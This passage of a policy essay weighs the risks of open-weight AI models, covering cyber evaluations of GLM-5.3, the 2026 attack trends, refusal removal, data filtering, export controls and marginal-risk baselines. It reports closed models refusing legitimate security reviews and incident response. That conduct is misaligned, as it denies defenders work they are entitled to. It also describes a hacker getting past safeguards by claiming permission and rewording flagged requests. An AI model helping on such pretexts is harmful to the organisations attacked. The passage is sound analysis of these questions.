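The two results for GLM-5.2 differ by 3 points, so a gap of about that size between different testers' scores means little. Z.ai wanted to advertise GLM-5.3 and Anthropic wanted to warn people about it, but both put it close to Mythos Preview. An open-weight model had thus made the jump that AISI could not predict in July, and within the lag AISI had measured.

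CAISI, which does not sell AI models, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 12 days before Anthropic published its own. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026) reports that CAISI's tests confirmed Anthropic's conclusions. AI agents write the articles for Le Fil IA, a French news service, so its report is weak evidence of how closely the two sets of results agreed. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

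Independent testing also supports Anthropic's criticism of the safeguards. Irregular tried 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents on the version that Z.ai had released, and Pogorelec reports that the model refused none of them. Nobody independent of Anthropic appears to have repeated the comparison with Claude, the part of the analysis most useful to Anthropic's business, but the criticism of GLM-5.3 doesn't depend on that comparison.

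Irregular's results on complete attacks were less alarming. GLM-5.3 finished three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen similar progress in GPT-5.2, released about eight months earlier. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. It seems to have nearly caught up with April's closed models at building a single exploit, but to remain further behind at planning and completing an attack with many stages.

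### From early doubts to the attacks of autumn 2026

Security researchers had worried about open models even before GLM-5.3. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported concern that GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking much cheaper and easier. In July, Saxe, who favours releasing the weights of American models, argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a capable model running privately was a greater threat than a closed one. He pointed out that criminal groups do many kinds of work and no single task holds most of them back. On this view, an exploit benchmark could underestimate the effect of a model that is fairly good at everything a criminal group does.

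By early October there was little sign of such an effect. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought such a release would have led to more incidents, but that these would have sped up an existing trend without creating a new kind of risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, had been public for over a month without much visible change. People who feared open weights had in effect made a testable prediction, and he thought it would soon be proved wrong.

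The argument relied heavily on one month. Attackers need time to learn a new tool, and victims may take weeks to discover a break-in, which many never disclose. The lack of reported disasters in early October was therefore weak evidence about what would happen by the end of the year, although it was good evidence against an immediate collapse of the world's computer systems.

Later that month, companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". The flaws affected widely used software, including GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his earlier argument but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry works with software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was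 the right word for it. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had warned of instability without predicting collapse.

Lambert still thought some of the April warnings were exaggerated. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, for example, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert found the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, but wrote that so far the chaos had affected only people who run large digital products. He was watching for failures of public infrastructure, which would be much worse than extra work for technology companies.

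A rise in disclosed flaws is ambiguous evidence of harm. Defenders who search more thoroughly also find more flaws, and a flaw does no harm if the software's maker fixes it before attackers use it. Even a working exploit is only part of an attack, as Lambert notes about a test in which staff at the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find and exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. A criminal with the same exploit would still have had to reach victims with it. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but cautions that the industry has such a long history of thefts that one more is weak evidence of a new trend.

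Counts of actual break-ins are better evidence. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that rate, a full month would bring about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the spring level. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, though the count doesn't show which tools the attackers used.

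According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to AI models. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

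The FBI's warning of 5 December was more worrying because of the targets. According to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026), campaigns using AI had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning doesn't establish that any of the targets were shut down, or that the failures Lambert was watching for had happened. But it suggests that he described the trouble in October too narrowly, as a problem mainly for large digital businesses.

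The British findings suggest that price mattered more than the ability to build advanced exploits. If attackers had mainly used AI to exploit unknown flaws, good security practice would have stopped fewer of them. The number of attempts rose greatly, while the damage from each success may have changed little. A capability threshold based on exploit-building would be poorly suited to this kind of harm, because a much weaker model can cause it if it is cheap enough. Such a threshold might still help against the more advanced attacks that GLM-5.3 has made possible for more people.

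### Open models and resold access to closed ones

Some of the autumn's attacks would have happened even if nobody had published model weights. The National Cyber Security Centre named open models and resold access as two sources of AI for attackers. Attackers who buy resold access use a model through somebody else's account, so the developer often doesn't know who they are. The developer can close the account when it notices the abuse, but the resellers' business shows that it doesn't always notice in time.

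The centre gave no breakdown between the two, so the share of attacks that depended on open weights is unknown. Even that share would overstate what open release added, because some of the attackers would have switched to something else. If A is the number of attacks that used open models, and s is the share of them that would have happened anyway, then open release added

$$\Delta A = A(1 - s)$$

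attacks. With invented figures, suppose attackers used open models in 600 attacks and resold access in 400. If half of the 600 would have gone ahead with resold access or with no AI at all, open release added 300 attacks out of 1,000. If closed developers became much better at stopping resale, fewer attackers could switch and the figure would rise towards 600.

The timing doesn't establish the cause either. The rise that the centre reported began in September, just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. But cheaper open models were already available, and closed models were improving too. The centre referred to cheap open models in general, and the FBI warned of attacks that used AI, which could mean open or closed models.

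In August, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found "open-source agents" in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The report doesn't establish that the attackers used a model with open weights, because an agent's software can be open-source while the model behind it is closed.

Other evidence is more directly about open weights. Le Fil IA reports that versions of GLM-5.3 altered to remove its refusals were already circulating online in September. People don't need their own hardware to use such models, since the notes to Lambert's podcast list two companies that sell access to models with their refusals removed. These services are as convenient as a closed model but lack its safeguards, and they could not exist without published weights. Le Fil IA also reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices,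 so the cost of running a capable model would deter very few criminals.

### What defenders did with open models

The clearest case of an open model helping a defender is Hugging Face's response to the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The company's staff first tried to use leading American models to investigate, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests. They used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, which had been public for only about a month. The Decoder reports that the company fended off the attack with considerable effort.

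Closed services cannot reliably distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's, so without an open model, Hugging Face would have had to work through the emergency without a leading model's help. The company hosts open models and has a commercial interest in their reputation, but the closed models still failed to help.

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes a less urgent case. Ng's team wanted to check the security of OpenWorker, its own open-source agent, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to complete the review. One stopped early, and the other service proposed handing the work to a less capable model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng says that several security officers have complained to him about similar refusals. He doesn't say how many flaws the open models found, so his account is better evidence that closed models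 refuse legitimate users than that open models make software much safer.

SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media describes 1,097 of these as medium to high severity, while Axios describes over 1,000 as critical or high, so it is unclear how serious they were. Z.ai also started a programme that lets maintainers of open-source software have a GLM model scan it for flaws.

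These discoveries are weaker evidence for publishing weights than the Hugging Face case is. Z.ai ran the models itself and could have found the same flaws, and offered the same scans, while keeping the weights private. Anthropic did much the same with a closed model, Mythos Preview, which it gave to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the flaws were counted differently, but they show that a developer can help many defenders without open release. Open weights matter most to defenders whom no developer of closed models has approved, or who need help before one can approve them.

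Finding flaws helps only if someone fixes them. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain in October, and he took the strain as a sign that the system was working. Large companies can hire more of these specialists, but a small firm or a volunteer who maintains a free program often can't. Lawfare considers it impossible to keep capable models away from criminals, and argues that governments should spend less effort on trying and more on strengthening the computer systems of public bodies and businesses.

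## What can prevent misuse after the weights are public

Kapoor and Narayanan would rely mainly on society's defences, while Seger and colleagues doubted that defenders could keep up with the most capable models. Which view is right depends a good deal on the kind of model.

A developer can build protection into the weights before publishing them. After publication, hosting sites and governments can make copies harder to get, and companies, police and victims can make the crime harder to carry out.

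### Refusal training and attempts to harden it

Refusal training, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, changes how the model responds much more than what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place. Someone with the weights can remove the wrapper with further training, which takes far less computing than teaching a model a subject such as virology.

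In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) noted that a few steps of fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals. They trained models against simulated attacks and reported that the resulting safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that in later tests the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the models less fluent.

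These defences often prove weaker than their inventors claim. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result in tests by outsiders is several hundred. It provides a standard set of nine attacks and tests them on 21 open-weight language models. A developer has little reason to rely on a defence until it has survived attacks by people who didn't invent it.

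Another approach, unlearning, is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. Tse and colleagues report that it has tended to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods.

### Removing material before training

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This requires training the model from scratch, but it leaves no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover.

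Stability AI used software to remove pictures that were likely to be sexually explicit from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, which it released in November 2022. The filter was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people. This made the model less useful, and users complained that it drew bodies badly. Two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1, made by training version 2 further on a less strictly filtered collection. The filter gave little lasting protection, because hobbyists could train the model further on explicit pictures in the same way. Many people also kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was already public and had no such strict filter.

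O'Brien and colleagues had much better results with language models. They trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. A program flagged the roughly 8 percent of documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed all of these. A milder one, used in the last stage of training, restored flagged documents that looked harmless when a second program checked them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

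The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored far lower than an unfiltered one, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of those other safeguards.

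This offers little protection in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05 percent of the text the models were trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. Later researchers put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. The harmless collection of papers and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make. A collection of dangerous material would need rarer expertise, though nobody knows how good the collection would have to be.

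The filtered models could still use information given to them, and they answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous topics, helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the passage can read it. This is only partly reassuring, because the novices in Zhang's study had the whole internet to search and still did much better with a language model.

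The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

### Viral sequences in biological models

The developers of Evo 2 filtered its training data to exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) therefore uses the model as a test case. Other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes and improved several abilities that could be misused. But no unfiltered version exists for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much ability the filtering had removed or how much of it they had restored.

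In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by training matched models with and without viral proteins. The models used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, and came in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. As the models got larger, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting how a mutation changes a viral protein, while the filtered ones improved only about 36 percent as much. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99 percent as much as the unfiltered ones. A developer could therefore filter a large protein model with little effect on most users, although the model would be less useful to people who study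 viruses to develop vaccines.

The protection did not last. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and even for the largest model it took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or less than $80 of rented computing. By the usual approximation, training that model on 315 billion tokens had taken

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.15 \times 10^{11}) \approx 5.7 \times 10^{21}$$

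operations. Undoing the filter therefore took about 0.4 percent as much computing as training the model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. But specialised models are usually small compared with leading language models.

Maiwald and colleagues measured the models' general skill with viral proteins, not their ability to cause harm, and they trained each model only once. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss from filtering. They conclude that filtering alone isn't enough and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. They did not publish their own models, data or fine-tuning code.

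### Why filtering suits some subjects better

The percentages misleadingly make protein filters look harder to undo than language filters. Much of the protection in O'Brien's study comes from the difficulty of assembling the right texts, whereas protein sequences are mostly in public databases. Sexual pictures are even easier to find, so a person who wants to restore what a filter removed from an image generator hardly has to look for data.

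Restricting training data offers some hope for biology. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing certain virus families from the training data mainly weakened their models on those families. Governments could therefore restrict new data on a few dangerous viruses without making most biological models less useful. Restrictions would do little about sequences that are already public, since people have copies of them.

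Filtering training data is a poor way to prevent cyberattacks. A model learns to find and repair software flaws from the same code and bug reports, so removing this material would make the model much less useful to programmers and defenders.

Maiwald and colleagues also describe experiments in which developers steer dangerous knowledge into a small part of a model's weights during training and then remove that part. A developer could give the full model to vetted users and publish the reduced one. This method would suit biology better than programming for the same reason that filtering does.

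### Hosting sites and licences

Most people who want an altered model download one someone else made. A few large hosting sites supply most of these copies, so their rules can reduce casual misuse.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, CivitAI banned all models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues had counted more than 34,000 of them. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that people had uploaded over 5,000 such models to Hugging Face. The ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find, but it showed that a determined group can quickly move a collection to another site.

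Deleting the original model achieves even less. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users had already uploaded copies. The millions of monthly downloads that Hawkins and colleagues recorded came after the deletion.

Sites find it harder to decide which language models to allow. A version of GLM that never refuses is useful to criminals, but also to a security team whose requests other models keep refusing. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers watch publicly hosted variants for signs of misuse, though this would miss any variants that people trade in private.

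The licence for the first Stable Diffusion models banned using them to exploit minors and required anyone who shared an altered version to keep the ban. Such terms give a developer grounds to act against a company that sells an "undressing" app, but they are little help against an anonymous user. Some developers don't impose them. Lawfare notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, and that licence lets people use the model for almost anything.

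### What export controls can reach

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that American export law does not cover published technology, so the Biden administration exempted open models from its rule on model weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

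The rule could apply to a model made from open weights only if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used for the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. In Maiwald's study, the restoration that took the most computation used about a millionth of that. The rule might have covered a company building a new leading model on an open one, but it would never have covered somebody who was only removing a safeguard.

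Open releases would also have weakened the controls on closed models, because the rule exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the rule would not have required American companies to get a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with fewer.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control access to closed models instead. On 12 June it told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, use its Mythos and Fable models. Somebody had reportedly found a way round the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce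 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department had previously held that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The government later removed the controls, according to NCUSCR, a non-profit that works on US-China relations.

The order took effect quickly because Anthropic controlled every copy. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and anybody could download it. According to Tech Policy Press, open models were exempt because nobody can contain a model's distribution after it is published. Used this way, export controls are most effective against models that a company already monitors.

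Export controls can still affect who builds and runs the next generation of models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the most likely one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule, formally cancels the January 2025 framework. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies from China and certain other countries.

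That could slow the training of future Chinese models, open or closed, and make it harder for some companies to run the largest ones. It won't affect an image generator that fits on a gaming computer. The government could also put Chinese developers on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them, but this would not remove copies of models they have already published. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put them on the list as of October.

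### Takedown duties and criminal law

For intimate images, most of the remaining protection comes after someone has made the picture. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Britain went further in early 2026, when creating such an image of an adult without consent became a crime even if the maker never shares it. European Union countries have until June 2027 to put a similar ban on sharing into national law.

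Forty-eight hours is a long time on a social network. Grok was producing about 190 sexualised images a minute in January 2026. At that rate a service would make another

$$190 \times 60 \times 48 = 547{,}200$$

before the deadline for removing the first one. The victim also has to discover the picture, and a takedown request can't reach copies in private messages. These laws are most useful against ordinary people, such as a student who makes fake pictures of a classmate, because police can often identify them and they have something to lose.

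Laws and platform controls can only partly prevent the spread of AI-generated child abuse material. Making and possessing child abuse material was a crime in many countries long before AI, but offenders who generate it at home and trade it on hidden forums are hard to catch. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill to criminalise AI tools designed to produce it, which would let police act against someone who has the customised model but no pictures. Platforms can block known images, but a generator can produce new ones that aren't in their databases.

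Banks can still stop a cloned-voice scam after the call by blocking the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to refund up to £85,000 to customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money by domestic transfer, which gives the banks a reason to stop suspicious payments. This protection works equally well whether the caller is a human impostor or uses a voice cloned with an open or closed model.

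### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders voluntarily, but coverage has serious gaps. In 2024, researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders that screening should have caught. That year, the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy.

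Design models also make screening harder, because they can propose sequences that don't closely resemble anything in the database. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that some AI-redesigned versions of known toxins got past the screening software that suppliers use. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

That is a good result for a defence that companies can keep improving after a model's release. But the remaining 3 percent matters more in biology than it would elsewhere, because one missed order could contribute to a pandemic. Screening also won't stop a state that makes its own DNA, or anyone with a DNA printer that doesn't check sequences.

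### Patching software

When a software maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a patch, meaning a corrected version. Once a user has installed it, that flaw is no use to any attacker, however capable the attacker's model. The trouble is that many users install patches late. Suppose half of the computers that still have a flaw get the patch every h days. After t days the share still exposed is

$$E(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

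If half of the exposed computers are patched every 30 days (h = 30), a quarter are still exposed after 60 days. If a model lets attackers build an exploit in 5 days instead of 60, 89 percent are still exposed when the exploit is ready. Automatic updates reduce h, which can offset some of the attackers' extra speed.

Microsoft patched the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, about two months before the attack disrupted British hospitals. The attack succeeded because so many organisations hadn't installed the patch. In November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which suggests that failure to install patches is still the main weakness. Patching is therefore a strong defence for a company with competent staff, but it gives little protection to a small clinic whose old equipment no longer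 receives updates.

Open models take months to match closed ones, and this delay helps defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology, because a vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

### Where a late defence exists

Defences that act after release work best when a criminal must still take several steps after using the model, as in voice fraud and most cyberattacks. They work least well against private abuse images, because creating the image is itself the crime, and against pathogens, because a single failure could be disastrous. A careful decision before release matters most for these two harms.

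| Model class and harm | In the model | In distribution | At the point of harm | Last good chance to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and video generators: intimate images of adults | Filtering is easy to undo and can spoil pictures of people | Hosting bans reduce casual access | Takedown and prosecution, usually after the harm has begun | Partly at release; later measures limit the spread |
| Image and video generators: child abuse material | As above | Little effect on private trading | Police work and removal; private production is hard to detect | Release |
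| Voice generators: fraud | No well-tested protection | Little effect | Call-backs, payment checks and refunds | After release |
| Biological design models: new pathogens | Filtering works but costs under $80 to undo in tests | Little effect on published weights | DNA screening, with serious gaps | Release, for the most dangerous abilities |
| General language models: help with known pathogens | Filtering lasts longest here, but fails if the user supplies the information | Chip controls may slow later models | DNA screening, with serious gaps | Before training and at release; screening is a partial backstop |
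| General language models: cyberattacks | Refusals are easy to remove; filtering would harm programming | Chip controls may slow later models | Patching and monitoring, strong where organisations do them well | After release for well-defended targets; release for the rest |

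## Choosing the baseline and counting successive releases

When harms are hard to prevent after release, it matters a great deal how well developers and officials estimate marginal risk beforehand. It isn't obvious what belongs in the baseline, and their choice can determine whether they judge a release too risky. Even with a sensible baseline, risk can build up over many releases that each add only a little.

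### One model, three baselines

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a language model that can help criminals break into small firms. In this invented example, criminals in one country will carry out 1,500 successful break-ins a year if the model is public, and the government objects to any release that raises the total by more than 10 percent.

| What criminals have without the release | Break-ins a year without it | Break-ins the release adds | Increase | Within the 10 percent limit? |
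|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and older hacking tools | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | No |
| Those tools and a closed model with working safeguards | 1,100 | 400 | 36% | No |
| Those tools and the best existing open-weight model | 1,450 | 50 | 3% | Yes |

Releasing the same model looks reckless if the baseline is web search and harmless if it is the existing open model.

The closed-model row also depends on how well the safeguards work. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. If safeguards that weak let criminals commit 1,400 break-ins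 with the closed model, the open release adds only 100, or 7 percent, and passes.

Real assessments show the same effect. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese ones. Z.ai and a critic could therefore make opposite but truthful claims about how the model's safeguards compare with the alternatives, depending on which models they chose as the baseline.

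The right baseline for a decision about a single release is everything that would exist without it. In the example, that baseline is 1,450 break-ins, because the existing open model will stay public whatever the developer does. The closed-model baseline is right if no comparable open model exists and the developer would otherwise sell access to its model. A comparison with web search measures how much harm AI models have made possible altogether. A government needs this total to decide how much to spend on defences, but the figure overstates the harm added by the newest model, because it includes harm that earlier models already allowed.

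Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what people can already get. The comparison should cover price as well as ability, since a cheaper model can add risk even if its test scores are no higher.

### How small additions accumulate

Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk as one way to assess open models, but they raise the objection that successive releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal.

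Suppose that each new open model raises the number of break-ins by 2 percent over the level just before its release. After twenty releases, the total has grown by a factor of

$$1.02^{20} \approx 1.486$$

which is an increase of about 49 percent. A country that started with 1,000 break-ins a year now has 1,486. A government that rejected only releases that added more than 10 percent would have approved all twenty, because each approved model became part of the baseline for the next.

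Researchers probably wouldn't detect the individual steps either. Even Hong's laboratory trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Twenty developers in a row could each truthfully report that their model had no measurable effect.

The objection doesn't prove that total risk is rising. If each release raised the number of break-ins by 2 percent and defenders then cut it by 2 percent, the total after twenty releases would be slightly lower than at the start, since 1.02 × 0.98 is just under 1. But someone who compares each model only with the one before it can't tell whether defenders are keeping up.

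How serious this is depends on the type of model. Image generators could easily add risk in small steps, because many companies can train one and each version may be a little more realistic or easier to use. But a government can count incidents of image abuse and notice the total rising. By contrast, if twenty releases raised the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic from 0.10 to 0.15 percent, the government might see no sign of the change.

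### Equivalent models released in the same week

Marginal risk gives its strangest answer when two developers publish equivalent models at about the same time. Suppose that no comparable open model exists yet, and that developers A and B each plan to publish one this week. Either model would raise break-ins from 1,100 to 1,500 a year. The other would add nothing, because a criminal needs only one. If H is the number of break-ins, then

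$$\Delta_A = H(A \text{ and } B) - H(B \text{ only}) = 1{,}500 - 1{,}500 = 0$$

and the same calculation gives zero for B. Each developer can correctly say that its own release adds nothing if the other goes ahead. But if neither published, there would be 400 fewer break-ins a year.

Developer A's claim depends on knowing what B will do. If there is a chance q that B will publish whatever A decides, then A's release adds

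$$(1 - q) \times 400$$

break-ins in expectation. Even if A is 80 percent sure about B, that comes to 80 a year. The timing matters too. If B were certain to publish, but three months later, A's release would bring the harm forward by three months and cause about 100 extra break-ins. A developer that says "someone else will release this anyway" should therefore have to say who, when and how it knows.

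### Replies to the accumulation objection

A regulator could assess releases in groups, such as all the open models that reach a certain ability within six months. It would then find the 400 break-ins that neither A nor B counted. It could also divide the responsibility between them by averaging what each adds over the two orders in which they might publish, an average economists call the Shapley value. Whoever publishes first adds 400 break-ins and the other adds none, so each is responsible for 200.

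Group assessment requires rival companies to reveal their plans before release, and a careful developer might have to wait because of a careless one. It also works poorly across borders, since an American regulator can't make Moonshot or Z.ai take part. Tse and colleagues recommend a less demanding approach, in which each developer periodically reviews whether the trend across releases means its threshold for publishing should change. A company can do this alone, but by the time it notices a worrying trend, the weights that created it are already public.

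Another option is to fix the baseline at a date, such as 1 January 2026, and compare every later release with the situation then. In the example of twenty releases, the fifth would take the total just over 10 percent above the starting level, and the government would refuse it. But the government would also go on refusing models that add nothing new. If foreign developers had already published equivalents, a ban would deprive people of a useful model without preventing any break-ins. The rule would also encourage developers to publish quickly, before others used up the allowance. As the date recedes, it gets harder to estimate what the world would have been like without models that everyone now uses. Officials could move the date forward, but they would then stop counting all the risk added since the old one.

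A government could also set a ceiling on total risk. With a ceiling of 1,300 break-ins a year, it would refuse a model that raised the total from 1,290 to 1,315, even though the increase is under 2 percent. This answers the objection most directly, because it limits the total that people care about. But officials would have to measure that total, including attacks that use closed models or no AI. They would also have to decide which developers may release models before the total reaches the ceiling. If foreign releases pushed the total past the ceiling, refusing domestic ones wouldn't bring it back down. For a pandemic, the ceiling would limit a small probability, which experts might estimate very differently.

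The last reply is to accept that refusing one release sometimes changes nothing. When criminals can already download an equivalent, a developer that withholds its model mainly hurts honest users. Anyone who accepts this has to rely on society's defences, since release decisions will no longer limit the total danger. The reasoning can also be self-fulfilling, since several developers may publish mainly because each expects the others to. Like other arguments from futility, it is more convincing for image generators than for a language model that would be the first open one at its level of capability.

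### Safety policies that refer to other developers' models

Developers' own safety policies sometimes use other companies' models as the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for AI abilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI introduced version 2 in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective".

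Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The clause could lead to a race. If several companies had similar clauses, a single careless release could give all of them a reason to lower their standards, and each could truthfully say that its own change made little difference. The condition about overall risk is also a marginal test, so the accumulation objection applies to it too.

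An open release could easily trigger the clause, since a dangerous open-weight model would almost always lack comparable safeguards. There is a reasonable case for adjusting when that happens, because if criminals can already get an ability from an open model, strict filters on a closed one mainly obstruct legitimate users, such as the Hugging Face staff whose requests American models refused during an attack.

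In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may not survive. OpenAI was then under pressure to be more cautious. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

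The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai helped write, sets precautions for an open model by comparing it with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them should get standardised tests, and one well below them needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry. This rule is convenient for Z.ai, because its models have usually trailed the best closed ones. Its baseline is also doubtful. If safeguards keep criminals from using the best closed models freely, an open model six months behind could still be the most dangerous one available to them. And as closed models improve, an open model with the same abilities would qualify for lighter precautions even if nobody had improved their defences.

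Tse and colleagues reduce this problem by adding fixed limits. They would suspend the release of any model that crossed certain red lines, regardless of how it compared with other models, and they would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

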